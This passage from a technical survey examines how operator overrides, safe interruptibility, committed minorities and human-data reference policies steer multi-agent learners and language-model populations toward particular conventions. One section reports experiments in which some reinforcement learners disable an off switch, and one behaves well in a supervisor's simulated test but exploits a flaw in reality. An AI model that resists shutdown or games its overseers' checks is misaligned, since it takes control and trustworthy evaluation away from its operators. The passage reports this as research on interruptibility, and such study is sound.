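Overrides can also make a good convention harder to reach. In the running stag hunt, suppose a safety rule makes one hunter hunt hare in a share t of rounds. The partner meets a stag hunter with probability (1 − t)p, and this must exceed 3/4 before hunting stag is worthwhile. The table gives the value that p must exceed in each game:

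| Share of rounds overridden | Matching game, overrides to action 1 | Stag hunt, overrides to hare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.375 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Suppose that in the matching game the first player starts by choosing action 1 in 42% of free rounds and its partner does so in 52% of rounds. Without overrides, both end at action 0 under replicator dynamics. If the operator forces the first player to take action 1 in 20% of rounds, the partner faces action 1 about 54% of the time and moves toward it. The first player also moves toward action 1, because its partner already chooses it more than half the time. Once both choose action 1 in more than half of free rounds, the operator can stop the overrides and the convention will last. If all starting points are equally likely and both players learn at the same speed, these overrides raise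 the share of starting points that lead to action 1 from 50% to about 59%.

In the stag hunt, overrides that force one hunter to choose hare in more than a quarter of rounds can break up an existing stag convention. The partner then does better with hare, even if the first hunter always chooses stag when free to do so. After both have switched to hare, ending the overrides does not return them to stag, because hunting hare together is also an equilibrium.

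The calculation does not depend on why the first player's behavior is partly fixed, and participants who never change their action affect a partner's payoffs in the same way.

### When the learning dynamics stay the same

El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the single-agent standard with one they call dynamic safe interruptibility. It does not ask whether the agents reach the best outcome. It has two conditions:

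1. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation, even as the chance of obeying an interruption approaches 1.
2. Given all the agents' current estimates, the situation and the action a learner is updating, the chance of any particular new estimate must not depend on how often interruptions occur.

They also call an update neutral if, once the joint action is known, it does not depend on the interruption rate, either directly or through the data it learns from. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa is not.

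El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners with a neutral update meet the standard if they explore enough, but that independent learners fail even with a neutral update. They prove the second result with a matching game in which an operator pushes one player toward action 0 and the other toward action 1. Suppose the second player currently favors action 1 but picks at random in 20% of its free rounds. Without interruptions, it takes action 0 in 10% of rounds. If the operator interrupts it half the time, this falls to 5%, so the first player's action 0 earns a reward half as often. A joint-action learner in the same game records a value of 1 for matching and 0 for not matching, and interruptions change neither value.

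The result for joint-action learners applies to their values but not necessarily to their choices, which also depend on what they expect the partner to do. If a learner predicts the partner's next action from its past actions, including forced ones, overrides shift the learner's choice exactly as they shift an independent learner's. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and say the standard should then cover the predictions as well.

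Independent learners can meet the standard if they receive a signal whenever the operator has interrupted any of them, and discard those rounds. In the matching game, the partner then learns only from uninterrupted rounds, and its threshold returns to 0.5. Bob's car would discard the moments when Adam braked by hand, so it would no longer learn that following closely prevents Adam from braking.

Discarding every round that contains an interruption can remove most of a large group's data. If an operator independently interrupts each of ten agents 10% of the time, only 35% of rounds have no interruption. Exploration must also fade slowly. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that one schedule is sufficient, but under it ten agents could each still be exploring 25% of the time after a million visits to the same situation. The researchers expect faster schedules to work in practice, because this one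 allows for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step.

Even when the standard holds, interruptions may favor one equilibrium, because they change which situations the agents visit and therefore which estimates the agents update most often. Suppose two hunters can go to a forest or a field, and an operator sends them to the field whenever the light is poor. Each update may be correct, but the hunters get more practice in the field and may settle there before they have learned to hunt together in the forest. Discarding the interrupted steps doesn't remove this effect, because the next step the hunters learn from starts in the field.

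### Discarding the wrong data

Discarding interrupted data can also introduce bias. An online note, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, gives an example with a single agent. Ignoring discounting, one action is worth 1/2 and another 1/3. The second sometimes leads to a situation where the operator always interrupts. If the agent deletes every episode that contains an interruption, only the better results of the second action remain, and they average 2/3. The agent then prefers the worse action, which also leads to more interruptions.

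The same mistake can determine which equilibrium learners reach. In the running stag hunt example, hare is the better choice if a partner hunts stag 60% of the time. Suppose an operator steps in after seeing a hunter alone with the stag, and the hunter deletes those rounds from its data. If the operator stops half of the lone hunts, the remaining data contain three successes for every failure, so stag appears to yield 3, the same as hare. If the operator stops more than half, stag looks better than hare. Two hunters that both learn from such data move toward stag, and once each hunts it more than 75% of the time, they will keep hunting stag even if they go back to using all their data.

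El Mhamdi and colleagues' method avoids this bias because they assume that interruptions depend on the situation before the agents act, not on how the round turns out. That assumption fails if an operator waits to see the result before deciding whether to interrupt.

### How the overridden learner responds

The learner whose actions the operator changes may adapt too. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared four algorithms, each learning alone: Q-learning, ordinary Sarsa, a version of Sarsa that uses its own policy's next action, and an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that earn more reward.

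In one task, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In a second, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. In a third, the agent could do a job in reality or in a simulation, and could exploit a flaw in either for extra reward. When the agent chose reality, a supervisor first tested its policy in the simulation and stopped the real job if the policy exploited the flaw there.

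| Algorithm | Off switch | Whisky | Job with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and modified Sarsa | Leaves it alone | Drinks | Tries to exploit the flaw in reality, and the supervisor stops it |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Disables it | Avoids | Stays in the simulation and exploits the flaw there |
| Evolution strategy | Disables it | Avoids | Behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality |

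Algorithms that ignore changes to their actions leave the off switch alone, but they also don't protect themselves from the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can get both results right by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment rather than as an override. Overrides can still affect a partner, because a Q-learner that ignores changes to its own actions receives rewards that depend on changes to its partner's actions.

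An overridden learner can also credit a reward to the wrong action. Suppose a safety filter in the running stag hunt replaces every choice of hare with stag, so both hunters earn 4 in every round. A learner that credits the action it carried out gives stag a value of 4 and leaves hare at its starting value. If that value is below 4, the learner keeps hunting stag after the operator removes the filter. A learner that credits the action it proposed gives both actions a value of 4. Without the filter, two such learners may choose at random. Each would then hunt stag 50% of the time, which is below the 75% threshold, so they would move toward hare.

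Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found a problem of this kind in robots that must not collide. Soft actor-critic, a common neural method, overvalued unsafe actions because a filter had corrected them during training. Without the filter, the trained policy collided in 98% of episodes. Gadipudi and colleagues instead trained policies on the actions the robots carried out, and had them imitate the filter in artificial near-collisions. Policies that relied only on nearby information then had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without the filter. The test measures safety rather than the choice of a convention, but it shows that good behavior under overrides can disappear when the overrides end.

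Keeping the filter on avoids this problem. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of a single agent's environment. It proves that an agent trained with an ideal filter can perform as well as the best safe policy if the same filter stays on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains two robot opponents together in this way, each with its own filter. In a game with several equilibria, such a filter would permanently change what each player learns about the other.

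### Tests with neural networks

The claim that overriding one learner can determine a group's convention still rests mainly on theory and toy examples. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work, warning that a network may overfit to the situations that interruptions produce most often. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to interruptibility when several parties deliberate in language. Liu and colleagues steered a Hanabi team to a chosen convention through one agent, but with added rewards and guidance rather than overrides.

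The closest experiments with neural learners come from Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Before a learner picks an action, their shield lowers the probability of actions that break a rule, sometimes to zero. In a stag hunt, pairs without a shield settled on hare and earned about 2 per round, while pairs whose shields ruled out hare hunted stag and earned 5. The score of 5 was measured with the shields still in place, so it does not show that the agents had learned to prefer stag.

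Chatterji and Acar also shielded only some members of a group of five in a stag hunt on a grid. The group caught more stags as more agents were shielded. The effect was strongest when all five shared one neural network, and with just two shielded agents, these groups clearly did better than groups that shared less. But training a shielded agent in these groups directly changes the network that unshielded agents use, so they can improve without learning from the shielded agent's behavior. Groups with separate networks are a better test of whether overrides influence partners, and they improved less. Part of their improvement must also come from the shielded agents themselves.

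Overrides can affect later behavior even after training has ended if the agents remember past events. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated drone whose neural network keeps a running memory of its flight. Temporary overrides disturbed this memory and made collisions more likely after the drone regained control. Giving the network information about the interruption reduced these collisions by 74% in the best design.

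That experiment had only one learner, but remembered overrides could also matter in a game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, forcing a cooperating player to defect once has the same effect as an accidental defection. Players that use win-stay, lose-shift soon return to cooperating, but under a stricter strategy a single defection can end cooperation permanently.

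## Committed minorities in populations

A committed minority is a group within a population that keeps to one convention whatever the others do. Its members affect their partners just as players whose actions were permanently overridden would. Weber's groups grew around a well-coordinated core, but a committed minority has to displace a convention that everyone else already follows. The number of members it needs to do this depends largely on how the others remember the past.

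### The naming game

Researchers usually study this question with the naming game, a model of how a population comes to share a word. Each member keeps a list of names for the same object, and each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a speaker and a listener at random.
2. The speaker says a name from its list, at random if it has several.
3. If the listener already has that name, both delete all their other names.
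4. If the listener does not have it, the listener adds it.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) used a version of the naming game with two names. At the start, everyone knows only the old name, except for a share p of the population that always says the new one and never learns the old one. In a large population, the old name stays dominant unless p is above about 10%, in which case the new one takes over completely.

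The tipping point is easiest to calculate if only the listener changes its list. Let r be how often people say the new name, divided by how often they say the old one. People who know only the old name learn the new one when they hear it, and people who know both drop the new one when they hear the old. These two flows balance when the people who know both are r times as numerous as those who know only the old name. By the same reasoning, the converts who know only the new name are r² times as numerous. Adding up what each group says gives

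p = r(1 − r) / ((1 + r)(2 + r)).

If 5% of the population is committed, this equation has two solutions, r = 1/7 and r = 2/3. The first is a stable equilibrium where the new name makes up 12.5% of what people say. The second, where the new name makes up 40%, is unstable and marks the edge of the old name's basin of attraction. As the committed share grows, the two points move closer together, and they meet when it reaches 7.2%, the threshold that *Opinion Dynamics and Influencing on Random Geometric Graphs* (2014) gives for this version. Above that threshold, the old name has no stable equilibrium, just as the wasteful technology had none under a high enough temporary tax.

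In the full game the threshold is higher, at 9.8%, because people who know both names also drop the new one after using the old one successfully. The outcome changes abruptly at the threshold. Just below it, 65% of the population still knows only the old name, and just above it, eventually nobody does.

A population below the threshold can still switch through a rare run of chance events. Xie and colleagues found that the average wait grows exponentially with population size, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Above the threshold, the time to switch grows only logarithmically with population size.

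Once everyone has dropped the old name, the committed members can leave and the new name will stay. If they leave earlier, the new name lasts only if people already use it more than about half the time.

The 10% figure assumes that anyone can meet anyone, the two names are equally good, a single success erases the alternative, and nobody is committed to the old name. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, relaxed some of the rules about how people voice and give up opinions, and still found a threshold. Baronchelli's review *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) puts the threshold between 10% and 40% when members differ in how committed they are. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) found that the threshold falls when the uncommitted members are divided among many names.

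*Evolution of opinions on social networks* (2011) covers the case where the majority also has committed members. In the listener-only version, extending the equation above shows that 5% of the population committed to the old name would raise the threshold only from 7.2% to about 8.7%.

### A test with people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. They each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not, although nobody's total could fall below zero. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates began entering a different one and did so until the end.

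In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the group, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name. In the other five, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other members switched. The share who switched was between 72% and 100% in groups with 25% to 27% confederates, and 100% at 31%. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

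Ten groups are too few to locate a threshold precisely, and none had a minority between 21% and 25%. The confederates also stayed to the end, so the experiment did not test whether the new name would last without them. It probably would have, because in every successful group a majority of the other members were already using it.

Centola and colleagues note that their result does not agree with the 10% threshold. Memory explains much of the difference. In their model, people remember the last several names their partners used and choose the most common one. With a memory of 12 names, the model correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices and gives a threshold of about 24%.

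If 24% of people's partners use the new name, about 1.1% of people will by chance have heard it from at least seven of their last 12 partners. These people switch, which makes others more likely to hear the new name and switch too. If people remember 100 partners, the committed share has to reach about 40% before a similar proportion of people hear the new name from a majority of them by chance, and the model's threshold is also about 40%. With a memory of four partners, the threshold is somewhat above 10%. As memory grows without limit, the threshold should approach 50%, the point at which the new name becomes the better choice.

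The threshold for people is therefore not a constant. Centola and colleagues say themselves that 25% should not be expected to apply everywhere.

### How one person can be enough

In *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021), people are slower to give up old names because they delete their other names only with probability β after a successful exchange. They also talk in groups, which can agree on a name only if every listener already knows it.

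The researchers simulated this game using records of face-to-face contact among 327 people at a French high school. With β at 0.336, a single committed person overturned the convention in 95% of runs. In a comparison run with β at 1, as in the ordinary naming game, one committed person made little difference.

If people seldom delete either name, most soon know both, and someone who knows both is equally likely to say each. The old name then loses most of the advantage of its initial majority, so one person who always says the new name can tip the population toward it. But if β, which governs how often people delete names, is too low, neither name replaces the other. With 3% of the population committed to the new name, both names remained in use at a β of 0.28, while the new name took over at 0.41. At high values of β, the old name survived.

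Longer memories protect the old convention in Centola and colleagues' model, but slow forgetting undermines it in this naming game. People in Centola's model remember how often they have heard each name, so a long history of agreement strongly favors the old one, whereas lists in the naming game record only which names a person has heard.

The single-person result also depends on the convention already being fragile. At low values of β, a population that starts with both names keeps using both, even with no committed members. The result therefore gives an operator little reason to expect that one committed member could overturn a convention among people who quickly settle on whatever works.

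Iacopini and colleagues found that very small and very large groups both helped the minority more than groups of intermediate size did. Large groups in which everyone knows the new name are rarer, but each agreement in such a group converts more people at once.

### When tipping fails

Changing carries no penalty in the naming game, but outside it the first people to change often face one. Suppose people each gain 2 from adopting a new norm but lose 5 times the share of the others who still follow the old one. Adopting it is worthwhile only once more than 60% of the others have done so. Everybody would be better off if they all changed together, but nobody wants to go first. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 raises the threshold to 80%.

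Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) tested a model of social tipping in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. Participants' preferences gradually shifted away from the existing norm. In 96% of the experimental societies, the model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. Harmful norms often survived because people wanted to avoid the cost of the transition. When participants could choose the penalty for nonconformity, they set it too high, which also kept harmful norms in place. Those who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than others did.

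People also differ in how many others must change before they will follow. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, examine what this means for a campaign that can persuade only part of a population and relies on the rest to follow. In a summary of the work, Efferson advises against starting with the people who are easiest to persuade.

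Suppose a population has 100 members. Thirty willing members will change once 20% of the population has changed, forty moderate members once 40% has, and thirty resistant members once 90% has. A campaign can persuade thirty people. The table shows how the outcome depends on which thirty it chooses:

| People the campaign persuades | Who follows them | Number who change in total |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 willing members | Nobody | 30 |
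| 30 members at random | The other willing members, then the other moderate ones | 79 |
| The 30 resistant members | The willing members, then the moderate ones | 100 |

The willing members would have followed almost anyone, so persuading them first leaves nobody to carry the change to the moderates. If the campaign persuaded a random thirty instead, most of the change would also last after the campaign ended. The nine resistant members it had persuaded might return to the old norm, but the other seventy would have no reason to. The example ignores that resistant people are harder to persuade in practice.

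Divisions between groups are another obstacle. If a tradition is part of a group's identity, its members may not follow outsiders who give it up. The University of Lausanne's summary, *Changing behavior*, therefore recommends studying how attitudes vary within and between groups before relying on social influence. It also warns that a population may not change even if individuals are open to change. The number of committed members is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome unless the other members are much alike.

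### Conventions among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli replaced the people with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Science Advances, May 2025). Each population usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model. Agents played in pairs, each picking a letter from a list of ten, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent had instructions to maximize its own score in a two-player game, with no mention of a population or a shared convention.

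Each agent's prompt contained a record of its last five interactions, and the agent's behavior changed only because this record changed. Its neural network weights stayed fixed, unlike those of the learners in earlier sections. Erasing the record would return the agent to its starting state. After five more interactions, earlier ones could no longer directly affect the agent's choices.

Populations built on each of the four models still agreed on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about the 15th round, and Llama 2 took longer. Populations also reached agreement in tests with 200 agents and in tests with all 26 letters.

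Some letters won much more often than others. With the whole alphabet, populations settled on A because single agents strongly preferred it from the start. But populations could also favor one letter when single agents had no clear preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

They studied it with only two letters, Q and M. The table shows how often agents without any history chose M, how many of 40 populations settled on it, and how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention:

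| Model | First choices of M | Populations that settled on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The bias comes from how agents respond to their histories. A Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and nearly always switched after one failure. After two failures, however, it favored M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played the letters in the opposite order went back to Q only 45% of the time. Across the likely histories, agents chose M in 56% of their third interactions. Each extra choice of M made M more likely to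 succeed for other agents, so this modest difference was enough to bring all 40 populations to M.

Testing single agents without a history would not have revealed this bias. Instruction training does not seem to have caused it, because a version of Llama 3.1 without that training also developed a preference once its agents had histories.

The evidence for Claude is weaker. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Overturning Q also took a committed minority of the same size as overturning M, which suggests that Claude had little or no preference between them. With another pair of letters, F and J, 24 of 40 Llama 3 populations settled on F, a split that could easily occur by chance.

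### How many committed agents it takes

To measure the critical mass, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's record with successful uses of one letter, then added agents that always played the other letter. The critical masses in the table range from one agent in 48 to two thirds of the population.

The rows differ in experimental setup as well as language model. The Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, and their populations were twice as large. In Centola and colleagues' model, a shorter memory lowers the threshold, so some of Llama 3's apparent weakness may come from the setup. Llama 3 also had only three runs per test, while the others had ten. For the other models, the committed agents had to succeed within 30 rounds, and smaller minorities might have succeeded with more time.

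Differences between the two letters within one model are easier to interpret because the setup was the same. Both letters earn the same reward, so the game doesn't explain why replacing M takes six Llama 3 agents and replacing Q takes only one. M has the larger basin of attraction because of how the agents respond.

Llama 3.1 is the extreme case. Agreeing on Q is an equilibrium of the game, but the population moved to M without any committed agents, even when every agent had only ever succeeded with Q. Ten committed agents can bring a population from M to Q, but it would very likely return to M once they left, so the change would fail the removal test. With the other three models, undisturbed populations kept whichever letter they started with. A new convention should therefore last after the committed agents leave, although the researchers did not remove them to check.

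### Are the models repeating known experiments?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) offer a less surprising explanation in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The agents may be reproducing published results on coordination games, which are probably in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same move as the best choice after a success. Fewer, though still many, predicted how the whole process would end.

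They also object that the simulation's code discards alternative names after a match, so agents must repeat the successful one.

The original researchers responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They say that discarding alternatives is a standard part of the naming game and does not explain how pairs that first agree on different names later come to share one. If every pair kept the first name it agreed on, the population would never reach agreement. They also asked the models whether the game involved one partner or a population, and the models always answered "one partner". The models therefore did not seem to recognize the population experiment whose results they were supposedly repeating.

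The reply also points out that an agent cannot work out whether to choose Q or M just from knowing the game. This is its best argument, because training data about coordination games cannot easily explain why a population prefers M when its members start out neutral, or why Llama 3.1 abandons a successful convention.

The results with committed minorities are weaker evidence than the reply suggests. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that agents reciting the standard advice would keep to the established convention. But switching after repeated failures is also standard advice, and an agent starts to fail once it meets enough committed partners.

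Barrie and Törnberg are right that the experiment does not reveal where the agents' habits come from. Repeating successes and copying a partner after a failure are enough to produce agreement, whether a model works these habits out or reproduces them from its training data. Someone who wants to steer these particular agents only needs to know how they respond. Where the habits come from matters more for predicting what agents would do in an unfamiliar game. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing agents in a newly invented game, though they doubt that such a test would be easy to design.

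### Networks and longer memories

In the experiments so far, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents on fixed networks in which each could interact with only three neighbors. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among ten letters, and remembered 2, 5 or 10 interactions. The researchers ran 432 simulations of 1,600 interactions each.

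Conventions emerged again, but often several at once. After about 200 interactions, most runs had three or fewer letters still in use, but only a minority had settled on one. In networks with tight clusters, pairs matched about nine times in ten by the end, though different clusters often kept different letters. Agents that connected clusters did worse than their neighbors because they kept meeting partners with conflicting conventions.

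Longer memories left more conventions in use in both kinds of network. In networks without tight clusters, the final rate of matching fell from 99.6% with a memory of two to 85.2% with a memory of ten. The same increase in memory made clustered networks settle faster, after about 190 interactions instead of 926, but slowed the others from 419 to 615. Clustered networks that settled early had usually become stuck with several conventions.

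The finding that language models form conventions without being told to also holds for another model family. Agreement across a whole population is less robust because it depends on which agents can interact. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to Claude Haiku 4.5, which made the same choice as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, so the responses are not peculiar to Gemini.

Their study had no committed minority, so it does not test the critical masses in the table. A rule of responding to partners' recent choices fit the agents' behavior better than a rule of repeating whatever had succeeded. The first rule is close to the one in Centola and colleagues' model, so longer memories may make a convention harder to overturn among these agents, as they do in that model. In a clustered network, where the committed agents are placed should also matter. A group large enough to convert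 its own cluster could leave the next one unchanged, because the few agents linking the two would still encounter the old convention from their other neighbors.

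## Example data and reference policies

A program joining an existing group must learn the group's convention, whereas a committed minority tries to replace it. Self-play often leads the program to a different convention, as it did in Hanabi. A few examples of the group's behavior, or a penalty for departing from it, can move the program into the basin of attraction of the group's convention.

### A few observed actions

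Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, added a small set of observed actions to self-play. Each observation records a situation and what a member of the group did in it. The designer trains a whole simulated group, in which each learner maximizes

expected reward + λ × (sum of the log probabilities it gives to the observed actions),

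where λ is a weight.

Suppose both learners in the running stag hunt have observed only stag hunting, and λ times the number of observations is 0.54. If both hunt stag with probability p, each follows a slope of 4p − 3 + 0.54/p instead of 4p − 3. The threshold for moving toward stag falls from 0.75 to 0.45, so two learners that start at 0.5 now reach stag. As with a temporary bonus, the designer can remove the data once the learners have passed 0.75.

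Learners that start below 0.45 settle at 0.30, which is not an equilibrium of the stag hunt. Without the added term, they go back to hare. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore recommend reducing λ to zero during training to be safe, although a constant λ caused no visible problems in their experiments.

They prove that the basin grows in a simpler setting, where two players take turns switching to their best reply. The observations affect only the starting policies, overwriting what each player would do in the observed situations. The proof assumes that when one player follows a convention in more situations, the other's best reply does so too. A start that is closer to the convention then stays closer after every reply, so the data cannot move a player out of the basin. Some observations also make the basin strictly larger. If a designer corrects a bad starting policy one situation at a time,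 some correction must bring it into the basin, and observing that situation has the same effect.

The experiments used neural networks in three games:

- In a traffic game, ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals and lost points for collisions. Twenty self-play runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to guide a newcomer to the right one.
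- In a communication game, a speaker had 20 symbols for telling a listener which of three landmarks was the goal. That allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different codes. A listener trained with a fairly small number of observations understood its new partner, while one that only imitated the data failed badly.
- In a stag hunt on a grid, ordinary self-play never found joint hunting. With a moderate number of observations, learners often did, and they earned almost as much as two hunters trained together.

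Twenty observations can show an agent which side of the road the others use, but they are too few to teach it to drive, and imitation alone did poorly in the traffic game. The agent learns the rest through self-play. The method relies on the group's behavior being close to an equilibrium, since self-play would otherwise move the agent away from that behavior.

### Human data in Diplomacy

No-press Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe without exchanging messages. Players need each other's help to make progress, and an order to support another player's attack works only if it matches the attack exactly. Many patterns of cooperation can therefore be stable, and a player who expects the wrong one does badly.

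*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, where an equal share of the score is 14.3%, a single DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games. A single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA therefore played well among copies of itself but poorly among human-like players. Two separately trained versions of DORA also did poorly against each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when one copy of either faced six of the other.

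Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, kept an agent close to human play with a penalty. Their reference policy τ, which they call an anchor, is a network trained to imitate human moves. The agent chooses a policy π to maximize

expected reward − λ × D(π‖τ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/τ(a)) over the actions a that the agent takes. It is zero if the policies are identical, and large if the agent often takes actions that are rare under the reference.

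If the other players' behavior is fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(reward/λ), where τ(a) is the action's probability under the reference policy and λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from it. Suppose the reference takes action A 90% of the time and B 10%. If both have the same reward, the agent keeps those proportions. If B's reward is 0.1 higher, the agent takes it 23% of the time when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01. A small λ lets the agent correct human mistakes that matter while still following human custom when the rewards are close. In Diplomacy, the penalized agent predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better.

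*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the penalty throughout self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. The agent plays with a weak penalty but allows for other players who stay closer to human habits. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%. An agent trained as a best reply to imitated human play averaged 23%, which is not clearly different from Diplodocus's scores given standard errors of about 4 points.

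The researchers also tested whether starting from human play is enough. One agent began self-play with networks trained on human games but had no penalty afterwards. It became worse at predicting human moves during training, as DORA did, while the version of Diplodocus with the stronger penalty stayed accurate and improved its score. The comparison works much like a removal test, and human-like play did not last without the penalty. The imitated policy contains blunders, so it is not an equilibrium, and nothing in self-play leads the agent to correct them as people would.

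### Later uses with people and in traffic

Similar methods then spread to games of pure cooperation. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu et al., 2022) applied human anchoring to Hanabi. Its agent did better with a varied group of human partners than expert players did. *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023) replaced the human data with a written instruction. A language model turned the instruction into a reference policy, and different instructions produced different Hanabi conventions. People coordinated better with the agents when they knew the instructions.

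In driving, *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) added a penalty for diverging from a policy that imitates human drivers. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, used a large pretrained traffic model as the reference, which raised a standard score for realistic driving from 0.710 to 0.741.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how little data is enough. They combined about 60 years of simulated driving with a reference trained on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving. Their penalty measures the divergence in the other direction, D(τ‖π), so it punishes a policy for giving low probability to what people do, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich's added term does. They then tested the policies among replays of recorded human traffic:

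| Human driving data | Collisions the policy caused | Drove off the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data produced nearly all of the reduction in collisions. Some of that reduction may reflect slower driving, since the penalized policies averaged 64 steps per trip instead of 38. But their average sideways distance from human paths also fell from 2.39 to 1.27 meters, so they seem to have learned more than caution. This is a limited test of coordination because the recorded drivers could not react to the policy. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the penalized policies still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

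### Why the penalty selects the nearest equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Some of these games have a continuous range of equilibria. For example, in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the first player can bluff with the lowest card anywhere from never to a third of the time at equilibrium.

Let u(σ) be the payoff that a strategy σ guarantees a player, and D(σ) its divergence from the reference. Let σ* be the strategy nearest the reference among those with the highest u. If the player instead chooses σ′ to maximize u − λD, then

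u(σ′) − λD(σ′) ≥ u(σ*) − λD(σ*).

Since u(σ′) cannot be higher than u(σ*), D(σ′) cannot be higher than D(σ*). As λ shrinks toward zero, σ′ approaches a strategy that has the highest u and is no farther from the reference than σ*. Only σ* meets both conditions. The penalty becomes too weak to outweigh any difference in payoff, but it still breaks ties between strategies with equal payoffs.

One test game has three actions, and a player is at an equilibrium if it takes the second exactly twice as often as the first. If the reference policy takes all three equally often, the nearest equilibrium is to take them 21.8%, 43.6% and 34.6% of the time. If the reference policy takes them 10%, 10% and 80% of the time, the nearest equilibrium is 6.4%, 12.7% and 80.9%.

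This game comes from *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026), which tests whether learning programs follow the rule. Leal used R-NaD, a method that penalizes divergence from a reference policy and periodically resets the reference to the current policy. In 180 random one-move games, R-NaD started from a uniform reference and reached the predicted equilibrium every time it converged. CFR+, a standard method without a reference, usually ended at a different equilibrium. For games with several moves, the rule remains a conjecture. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD bluffed 18.0% of the time instead of the predicted 20.1%. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) attributes this gap to a small, removable error rather than a different target.

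### Choosing the equilibrium through the reference

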